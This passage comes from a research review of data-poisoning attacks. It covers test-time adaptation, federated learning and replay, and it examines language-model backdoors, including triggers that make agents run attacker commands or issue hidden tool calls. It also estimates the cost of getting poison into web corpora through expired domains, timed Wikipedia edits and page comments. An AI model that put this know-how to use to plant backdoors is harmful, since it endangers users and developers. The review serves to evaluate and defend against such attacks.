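An experiment to settle this would hold the network, stream, ratio and pixel limit fixed and compare uncertain with confident poisoned images, both in separate batches and in batches shared with benign images, with and without the filter. It would measure benign error and the share of poisoned images the filter rejects. If the explanation above is right, the filter will work well only when the poisoned images are uncertain and in separate batches. In the confident condition, the attacker should also know the filter's threshold and aim for an entropy just below it, because the low-entropy attack of Su and colleagues was not designed to pass any particular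 filter.

### Attacks that a trigger switches on

An attacker who wants to avoid affecting most users can use the sample-wise attack, which makes the model give a chosen label only to images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch stuck on an object or a faint wave pattern laid over the picture. The attacker designs the trigger but doesn't see the victims' images that carry it. The attacker knows the model's starting parameters, but not the adaptation method or any later state of the model.

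To prepare, the attacker repeatedly splits their own pictures at random into three groups. The first group gets the trigger and represents the victims. The second gets the pixel changes the attacker is optimising. The third is unchanged and represents the other users. One loss rewards the target label on the first group, and the other penalises any change in the predictions for the third. Because the groups change each time, the pixel changes have to work for many mixtures of images, which helps them work for a batch the attacker has never seen.

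In 99.9% of the steps, a change that helped one of the two losses tended to hurt the other. Adding the losses together reduced the attack's success to 37.7%, so the final method follows the first loss closely and accommodates the second only where doing so does little harm to the first. This method raised success to 91.0%, averaged over five adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C with the wave pattern.

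Against TENT, the attack made the model assign the chosen label to 89.6% of images with the wave-pattern trigger on CIFAR-10-C and 96.8% on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, both figures were below 3%. The experiments put the trigger on 5% of the images, but these were the attack's targets, not the attacker's own images. The 5% is therefore not a poisoning ratio, and dividing the success rate by it would be meaningless.

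These results show that an outsider can use the fast route. The attacker's images must be in the same batch as the victims', but the attacker doesn't need to see the other images in it. Shared batches are therefore dangerous even when customers' data stay private.

An operator without labels would struggle to notice the attack. It only slightly changed how often the model predicted each class, with a divergence of 0.006 from normal behaviour, compared with more than 0.03 for the Feature Collapse Attack. Operators who want to catch this attack should monitor more than class frequencies, which can stay stable while accuracy falls if, for example, the model confuses cats with dogs and dogs with cats in equal numbers. Another of the paper's measures, which tracks whether predictions stay the same when the image is slightly distorted, changed more under this attack than under an adapted version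 of Su and colleagues' attack (21.1 against 18.1 on CIFAR-10-C).

In the same experiments, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against median batch normalisation. The attacker had prepared the images on a model with ordinary batch normalisation, as Rifat and colleagues did when they found the defence largely ineffective. Two groups with different attacks have now bypassed the defence this way, which makes it more likely that the strong results Park and colleagues reported for it came partly from the difficulty of optimising an attack through a median.

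CoTTA did better at first, reducing the attack's success to about 13%. Success rose again to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the poisoned images, even without optimising against CoTTA specifically. The attacker's goal here was different from raising everyone's error, so this result doesn't overturn the figure of about 20% in the defence table, but it suggests that the figure would rise if the attacker prepared for augmentation and averaging.

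The pixel limit in these experiments is 16/255. The paper cites Su and colleagues for that setting, but their appendix gives 0.3, so an evaluator who wants to reproduce or compare the two attacks should check the limit in the code.

### Poison that travels between devices

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending parameter updates to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. *FedPoisonTTP* combines this with test-time adaptation. Each device adapts the model to its own unlabelled images, and the averaging passes what it learned to the other devices. A malicious device never shares a batch with its victims, so its poisoned data can affect them only through the shared parameters.

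The attacker sees the shared model at the start of each round, which is more than an outsider sees in the protocol of Su and colleagues. The attacker cannot see the next shared model, because it depends on the other devices' updates. To predict it, the attacker estimates those devices' contribution from how the shared model changed in past rounds and adds the effect of the planned poison. The attacker then crafts images against the predicted model. The attack objectives and the requirement that features look benign follow Su and colleagues.

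In the main experiment, five of ten devices were malicious and poisoned half of each of their batches, so 25% of all images were poisoned. With standard averaging and TENT, the honest devices' accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C, or about 0.1 and 0.5 points per percentage point of poisoned data. Even with this large share of poisoned data, accuracy fell only slightly on CIFAR-10-C, the easier benchmark.

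CoTTA lost more accuracy than TENT, falling from 81.6% to 74.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 65.9% to 50.7% on CIFAR-100-C. *FedPoisonTTP* attributes this apparent reversal of the earlier finding to the larger number of parameters that CoTTA updates, but a control in the same table weakens the comparison. When the devices shared nothing, so poison could not reach the honest ones, CoTTA's accuracy on them still fell by 3.3 and 4.5 points. Something other than poison must have caused that, perhaps a difference in the test images. Subtracting it leaves losses of about 3.5 and 10.8 points, compared with 3.1 and 11.6 for TENT after the same correction. CoTTA was therefore about as vulnerable as TENT here, and much more vulnerable than in the tests of Su and colleagues, where it was nearly immune.

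Having direct access to the model instead of an estimate hardly helped this attacker either. The strongest version of the attack lowered the honest devices' accuracy by about half a point more on each benchmark.

Accuracy under attack appeared to depend heavily on batch size. When batches shrank from 200 to 10, average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 71.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 63.5% to 47.0% on CIFAR-100-C. *FedPoisonTTP* explains that a large batch dilutes the poison, but the malicious devices poisoned half of every batch, whatever its size. Smaller batches give noisier statistics, which can lower accuracy without any attacker. They also increased the number of averaging rounds from 75 to 1,500, which gave poisoned updates more chances to spread. A run with batches of 10 and no malicious devices would show how much of the loss the attack caused.

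## Evidence from retrained, federated and language models

Test-time adaptation updates a model on every batch, without labels. Many other systems also learn from data that outsiders supply, but more slowly. A spam filter may retrain each week on messages that users report, phones may jointly train the model that suggests the next word, and developers train language models on text from the public web. Small amounts of poisoned data can harm all of these systems, but the harm takes different forms. For language models, the poisoning ratio is a poor predictor of how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

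### Classifiers that retrain on outside data

The clearest case of a small share of poison causing a large general loss comes from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) added three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones to the training data of a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its test error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Poison made up 2.9% of all the data, so each percentage point of it added about 7.2 points of error on Enron and 5.8 on IMDB. The insiders who attacked test-time adaptation added about 1 point of error per point of poison on CIFAR-10-C and at most 3.8 on ImageNet-C.

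These losses occurred even though the defender cleaned the data before training. Koh and colleagues tested five automatic filters, which discard, for example, data points that lie far from their class average or nearest neighbours, or that a first model fits badly. The filters stopped all the older attacks they tested, but the researchers got their own attacks through by placing poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal, and by searching only for examples that the filters would accept.

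By the earlier argument about best-fitting rules, a classifier that minimised its number of training mistakes would have lost much less accuracy. If the best linear rule misclassifies 3% of clean examples, the classifier's error would rise to 6% at most, ignoring the filters and the difference between training and test data. A support vector machine instead minimises a penalty that grows with an example's distance from the correct side of the boundary, so a few examples can have a disproportionate effect, which is probably why the damage was so large. Lu and colleagues found a similar loss, 23.0 points, for logistic regression at the same ratio.

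The attacker in these experiments sees the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues defend this by arguing that a defence should hold even against someone who knows that much. The 24% figure therefore shows what an expert attacker can do with 3% poison, and is weak evidence of what a spammer with a few email accounts could do. The filters were also automatic, and a person reading the poisoned examples might have found them odd.

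More recent work often studies a different harm, the backdoor, which is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with label flipping, which gives training examples wrong labels to lower accuracy generally. It tests both attacks at several poisoning ratios on logistic regression, linear support vector machines and random forests, using images of digits and clothing. It measures accuracy on clean inputs for both attacks, and for backdoors it also measures how often the trigger works.

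### An attack that poisons no data

Replay methods mix stored examples into later training to keep the model from forgetting earlier tasks. They held up comparatively well against a few poisoned tasks in Hu and Duan's experiments. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) studies an insider who controls only which stored examples the model sees again.

This insider can't alter images, labels or parameters. They can read the labels of the stored examples and a log of how badly the model did on each. Two limits apply, both of which an auditor could check from ordinary records:

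- The amount of replay stays fixed. With 500 stored examples and the default setting of 0.1, the model replays 50 at each step.
- The mix of classes must stay within a distance of 0.1 from the normal mix. If distance means total variation (the share of examples that would have to change class), the insider may reassign five of the 50. With ten equally common classes, that is enough to remove one class from replay and double another. A second version of the attack uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead.

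On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, the standard replay method reached a final accuracy of 50.4% without an attack. The Kullback–Leibler version of the attack lowered this to 29.3%, and the total-variation version lowered it to 25.1%. Across four datasets and four replay methods, the Kullback–Leibler version lowered accuracy by 8.8 to 32.7 percentage points. The poisoning ratio was zero in every case, so damage per poisoned point is undefined. An evaluation that describes attackers only by their share of the data would miss this attack.

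It is less clear that the class mix caused the harm. In the CIFAR-10 runs just described, 95% of replay batches used at most 5% of the permitted distance, enough to swap about one example in 50. Sharshar and colleagues also ran a version with class quotas but no preference for harmful classes. This version lowered the accuracy of another replay method, ER-ACE, from 65.2% to 45.1%, about two thirds of the loss under the full attack. Much of the harm may therefore come from something else the altered sampler does, such as which examples it picks within each class. A run with the same sampler and the normal class mix would help to separate the two effects. Either way, an operator who relies on replay has to protect both the examples and the code that selects them.

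### How federated learning averages updates

In each round of federated learning, the server picks a few of the participating devices, called clients, and sends them the current model. Each client trains it on local data and returns the change in its parameters. The server then computes

new model = old model + η × (average of the changes),

where η sets the size of the step. An attacker who controls one client can submit an enormous change and move this average as far as they like, just as one extreme activation can move a batch mean.

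Earlier papers on attacks that lower general accuracy usually gave the attacker 20% to 50% of the clients, and *FedPoisonTTP* gave the attacker half of the devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) object that this is unrealistic for services with many users. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, in which the attacker feeds bad data to the app and the device computes its update as usual. For model poisoning, in which the attacker breaks into the device and writes the update directly, they put it at about 0.01%. They base these limits on surveys of the field and discussions with experts, and nobody has measured them.

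The table gives the accuracy they report at those shares when the server uses plain averaging. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. For FEMNIST, the results section instead gives a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, so the exact values are uncertain.

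Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That is hard to accept for model poisoning, where the harm looks small only because the assumed share of compromised clients is so small. If 0.01% of clients cause a loss of 10 points, the damage per percentage point of clients is 1,000, and even the lower figure of 2 points gives 200. No attack on test-time adaptation comes near that.

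Shejwalkar and colleagues' accuracy measure also understates the harm, because it compares the best accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, the server picks a malicious client about once in 200 rounds. They note that under plain averaging, a single malicious client prevents any further learning. The reported accuracy may therefore mostly reflect how far training got before the first malicious client was picked. This measure is fair for an operator who notices the collapse and restores an earlier copy of the model, but the final model could be useless.

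The evidence that federated learning can withstand a small share of malicious clients is much stronger when the server limits the size of each update. Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, they can shift the average update by at most 0.001τ per round over the long run. Norm bounding takes hardly more computation than plain averaging. With norm bounding or either of two rules that need more computation, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending forged updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding and not at all with the other two rules.

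Limiting how much data each client may contribute protected well against data poisoning. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, losses were negligible with up to 1% of clients malicious, even when each of these clients held 1,000 times as much data as an average honest client. In federations of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective. They consider model poisoning unlikely there because it would require a lasting break-in at a professionally run institution.

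*XFED* (2026) takes a different view of how many clients an attacker can reach. It argues that malware, a widespread software flaw or a tampered update could compromise a significant number of devices at once, and its attack doesn't need those devices to communicate with each other. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already considered a similar scenario. They argued that anyone with such a network of phones could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware, and that an insider at the app's maker would probably control the server too. The disagreement is about attackers' motives as much as their abilities, and the profit argument applies less to a competitor or a state that wants the service to fail.

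### 250 documents in a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as language models and their training data grow. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to each corpus.

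They measured the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of a model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect was about the same even though these shares differ by a factor of more than 20.

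Further experiments tested more directly whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model, Pythia, with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, perhaps because the model has to learn from them over a certain number of separate training steps.

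The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For each poisoned example, the researchers also included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The added clean data consisted of harmless instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what a large surplus of refusals would do.

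### Follow-ups from 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a command of the attacker's choice, which is much more harmful than producing gibberish.

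The backdoor survived. With 0.1% poison and an ordinary-looking trigger, a company's name in a file path, the model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. If all prompts were equally easy to attack, these figures would correspond to about 8% and 0.35% per try, but prompts differ, so the true averages may be higher. Hu and colleagues defend using 32 tries on the grounds that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

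Larger models were easier to attack. With the ordinary-looking trigger, success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so this comparison isolates the effect of model size but can't separate the effect of the amount of poison from that of its share of the data. It also doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for such an attack, because the poison made up 0.1% of this corpus, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues used. At 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still succeeded sometimes.

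*SilentCall* (2026) tests whether a backdoor's success in fine-tuning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. The backdoor makes an agent issue a hidden tool call. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. It became common from about 1,000 examples, and near the boundary the outcome depended on the random seed. The clean data varied only fourfold in size, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range of Souly and colleagues. But it does show that a large share doesn't help an attacker who has too few examples.

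The number of poisoned samples required depends on the behaviour and the method. It was somewhere between 100 and 250 for gibberish and around 750 to 1,000 for hidden tool calls. "Near-constant" means that for a given behaviour and method, the number changes little as the amount of clean data grows.

### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

A simplified example shows why the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. Suppose one parameter of a model responds only to the trigger. Its gradient on each document is the model's error multiplied by 1 if the trigger is present and by 0 if it is absent. Even a million clean documents would therefore not undo the change that the poisoned ones made to that parameter.

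By contrast, the poisoned share is the right measure for systems that average their data, such as a normalisation layer or the centroid detector described earlier. Each honest value dilutes the attacker's, so ten times as much honest data reduces the attacker's effect about tenfold.

Real networks have no parameter that responds to the trigger alone, so clean training can still disturb a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data after the attack, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. An attacker may therefore have to keep adding poisoned data to a model that keeps learning, though nobody yet knows how often.

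In some cases, adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. Next they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, which reduced the poisoned share of the data from 100% to less than 5%. With this mixture, the copy gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

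The proposed explanation is that the model can't learn from the poisoned lists alone whether the German goes with the number task or the name, because every list contains both. If the model links German to the task, an unrelated question from Michael won't get a German answer. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clean data unrelated to numbers did not produce the effect by itself.

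The effect also occurs without language models or hidden signals in lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 images of 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of those four digits, the model classified 9.8% of them as 7s. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure was 60.5%.

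However, adding clean data can't make up for having too few poisoned examples. In an experiment with old-fashioned bird names, a model trained on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones answered 77.3% of Michael's questions in a nineteenth-century manner. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, the figure was 7.7%. When Clarke and colleagues held the number-list dataset at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and were absent at both 0% and 100%. An evaluator who tests a suspicious dataset by itself could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

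### Effort and harm need different measures

The count of poisoned items is the number an attacker must make and deliver. If poisoning a language model takes 250 documents however large the corpus is, their share shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows, which can be mistaken for growing safety although the attacker's task is no harder. Whether the documents reach the corpus depends on the cost of placing data on the web. In a federated system, a small share can make an attack look easier than it is, since 0.1% of an app's billion installations is a million devices.

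None of the language-model results show that a few hundred poisoned documents lower a model's general accuracy. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent and did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests. In the agent experiments of Hu and colleagues, the largest models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks when poisoned and 58.3% when not, and they ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger. Benign error, the main measure of harm in the work on test-time adaptation, hardly changed.

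A backdoor raises average error by roughly the share of requests that contain the trigger times the attack's success rate on those requests. If one request in 100,000 contained the trigger and the attack always worked, average error would rise by 0.001 percentage points. No accuracy test would detect that increase, yet each of those requests could give the attacker control of a user's computer. A backdoor can therefore be a serious security problem without showing that a small share of poisoned data ruins accuracy.

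The poison rate is still a sensible variable for studying damage to a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) separates this damage from backdoors, which need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, and studies how a language model's overall quality falls as the poison rate rises.

The table lists the main results. Its third column includes different kinds of harm, so the rows don't form a ranking.

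| System | Ratio or count | Kind of harm | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spam filter (Koh and colleagues) | 3 per 100 clean examples, or 2.9% of the total | General: test error rose from 3% to 24% | Sees the training data, test data and training method |
| Continual learner with replay (Sharshar and colleagues) | No poisoned data | General: accuracy fell from 50.4% to 29.3% on CIFAR-10 | Insider who controls which stored examples the model replays |
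| Federated learning, plain averaging (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | 0.1% of clients | General: best accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2 points, or about 5 by another figure in the paper | Controls the data on those devices |
| Federated learning, plain averaging (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | 0.01% of clients | General: best accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10 points, or about 2 by another figure in the paper | Controls the devices and sees the shared model |
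| Federated learning, norm bounding (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Up to 1% of clients | General: less than 1 point in most settings | Either of the two above |
| Language models, first stage of training (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents, or 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Trigger only: gibberish | Adds documents to the training text |
| Language-model agent with 4 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 0.1% of tokens, or 100 million | Trigger only: ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts | Adds documents to the training text, without knowing how training works |
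| Language-model agent, fine-tuning (*SilentCall*) | At least 750 examples, commonly about 1,000 | Trigger only: hidden tool call | Adds examples to the fine-tuning data |
| Small digit classifier (Clarke and colleagues) | 500 images, with 9,000 matching clean ones | Trigger only: 60.5% of patched test digits read as 7 | Adds mislabelled images to the training data |

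## What share of the data attackers can control in practice

In the experiments described so far, the researchers gave the attacker a share of the data, from a few hundred documents to half of all traffic. A real attacker has to obtain that share by buying web addresses, editing public pages, posting comments or submitting inputs through accounts. Researchers have estimated how much web data an attacker could control with some of these methods and what that would cost, but there is much less evidence for systems that learn from their users' inputs.

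### Buying and editing web data

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone training on one has to download the pictures, sometimes years after its makers compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of a dataset an attacker could take over this way. They counted a domain as expired if four lookups, made from two data centres in May and August 2022, all failed. The last column of the table counts only images on domains that a registrar was also offering for sale.

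| Dataset | Year | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

An attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the datasets for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. But even buying every expired domain in LAION-400M would give an attacker control of only 0.71% of its images, far less than the 5% to 50% in the experiments on test-time adaptation.

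A targeted attack can succeed with a very small share of the data. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on that copy. The model mislabeled a chosen image in 60% of attempts, although the attacker could not change any captions.

The second method exploits Wikipedia's schedule for publishing copies of itself. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before the copying program reaches an article stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues could predict the copying time of most articles to within about 30 minutes. They estimated from past editing records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

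The 6.5% is the success rate of a single well-timed edit, so getting 250 poisoned articles into a copy would take about 3,850 edits. It would also be the share of all articles poisoned only if the attacker edited every article once. Carlini and colleagues expect rate limits and bans to keep an attacker well below that share, but they made no edits to test this.

Some of these attacks have since become harder. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change whenever a file changes. The most popular download tool can now check them, which blocks replaced images. But the check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three datasets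 released after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings came without hashes.

### Posting comments for a crawler to collect

Wikipedia is a small part of the text that current language models learn from. In Dolma 3, a public training corpus, it makes up 0.067% of the documents. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of much of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of that material an attacker could reach by posting comments on other people's pages:

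1. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages.
2. When they replaced those comments with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the step that extracts plain text from a page.
3. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for layout, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share. Advertisements also put text on someone else's page, but they failed because the extracted text didn't include them.

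In Souly and colleagues' work, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

That figure is too high in one respect, because a sensible attacker would post only on pages that have comments, which would take about 6,300 posts. But 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 documents. The inserted text averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,700 tokens. Matching that amount of text would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than 200,000 posts. Nobody has established whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more here.

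Graf and colleagues also inserted their text into saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. Their estimate therefore doesn't account for moderators, spam filters and sites that block automated posting, all of which would lower the attacker's success rate.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which removes some kinds of poison more than others. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the strings meant to trigger gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

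### What practitioners report

Most companies don't train on a copy of the web. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can access. They recruited participants through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts, and ran the anonymous 43-question survey from April to July 2023. About half of the participants had models in production.

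Of these participants, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. An attacker might still tamper with data before the company collects it, so the survey also included a question on what share came from public sources. The table compares the answers with the share of training data that attackers alter in published research. Another 20.7% of participants didn't answer. Two of the figures are upper estimates because the questionnaire used different bands.

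| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this share | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Participants with this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers usually study the range that is least common in practice. The gap between research and practice is probably wider than their table suggests, because the last column shows how much data comes from public sources, and an attacker would control only a fraction of those sources. If a company takes 40% of its data from the web and an attacker controls 0.01% of that data, the attacker controls 0.004% of the company's data.

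The survey could also understate the risk, because a participant could reasonably call a company's private data inaccessible to outsiders even if it includes uploads, ratings or spam reports from customers.

A model that adapts to its inputs learns from every query, so the answers about queries are more useful than those about training data. Of the participants, 36.5% said outsiders could submit no queries at all, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, about 13% allowed a larger but limited number, and about 16% set no limit. The 8,000-image attack on TENT by Cong and colleagues would take 80 accounts under a limit of 100 queries per account, and one account if there were no limit.

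The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and Grosse and colleagues estimate its margin of error at about 6 percentage points. They did not ask whether participants' models adapt during use. The query figures therefore describe AI services in general, and operators of adaptive models may set different limits.

### Documented attempts to poison a learning system

Spam filtering provides the clearest evidence that people attack systems while the systems are learning. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large campaigns of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. He does not give the share of reports that were false or any measure of damage to the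 filter.

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used bots to control large collections of hijacked webmail accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let the spammers' machines keep sending for longer before the provider blocked them. The attackers did not need to open new accounts, because they voted from accounts that had belonged to ordinary users.

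In a 2008 laboratory study, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from users' mail, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. That result can't be assumed to hold for Gmail, which combines several classifiers with a system that scores senders' reputations. Without knowing what share of reports were false, nobody outside Google can tell whether the four campaigns failed or, if they did, whether they were too small or the filter resisted them.

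Tay is more famous but much weaker evidence. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Many of the tweets were offensive, so the harm is clear. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, but it didn't explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld noted at the time. Tay may not be a case of poisoning at all. Many people believe that it learned phrases from users who told it to "repeat after me", but repeating a phrase on request requires no learning. The attackers' share of Tay's conversations is also unknown.

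The best-known recent case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The Alliance says the articles enter the chatbots' training data, but NewsGuard measured the chatbots' answers, not their training data.

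A later audit found far less repetition. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tested four chatbots with 13 prompts sent from two cities. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The study attributes the references to gaps in the available information, which leave a chatbot with few other sources on a topic. The test was small, and the choice of prompts could explain much of the difference between 5% and a third.

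Neither figure shows that the articles changed any model's parameters, because a chatbot with web search can repeat a page it has only just found. That is a weakness, but it isn't poisoning in the sense used here. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that pages ordinary users can write on made up 16.7% to 23.4% of the addresses that three automated research tools retrieved. Someone can therefore influence such a tool without tampering with its training data.

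If the articles did enter training, the harm would probably depend more on their share of the text about a subject than on their number. The 3.6 million articles are more than 14,000 times the number needed for a backdoor, but a false claim about Ukraine, unlike a backdoor trigger, competes with a great deal of accurate reporting.

Some people poison data openly, as a protest. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recounts how artists on ArtStation uploaded pictures reading "NoAI" after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, to taint future training data. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a growing movement in 2026 with the same aim, whose supporters discuss flooding the web with misleading text. Both accounts are good evidence of motive, but neither gives a figure for the share of any training set that the protesters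 reached or an example of a model that got worse.

Searches of news reports and research papers turned up no confirmed attack on a deployed system that uses test-time adaptation. The searches were for poisoning incidents in general, so they could have missed an attack of this kind.

### What limits an attacker's share of live traffic

An attacker who wants to control a share b of the inputs to a live service must send b/(1 − b) inputs for every honest one. A 20% share, for example, takes one input for every four honest ones. The difficulty therefore depends on how many honest inputs arrive while a batch fills, which can vary greatly over a day.

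A hypothetical service receives 100,000 honest images a day, groups images into batches of 200 in order of arrival, and allows each account one image per minute. The table shows what an attacker would need in order to supply 20% of each batch.

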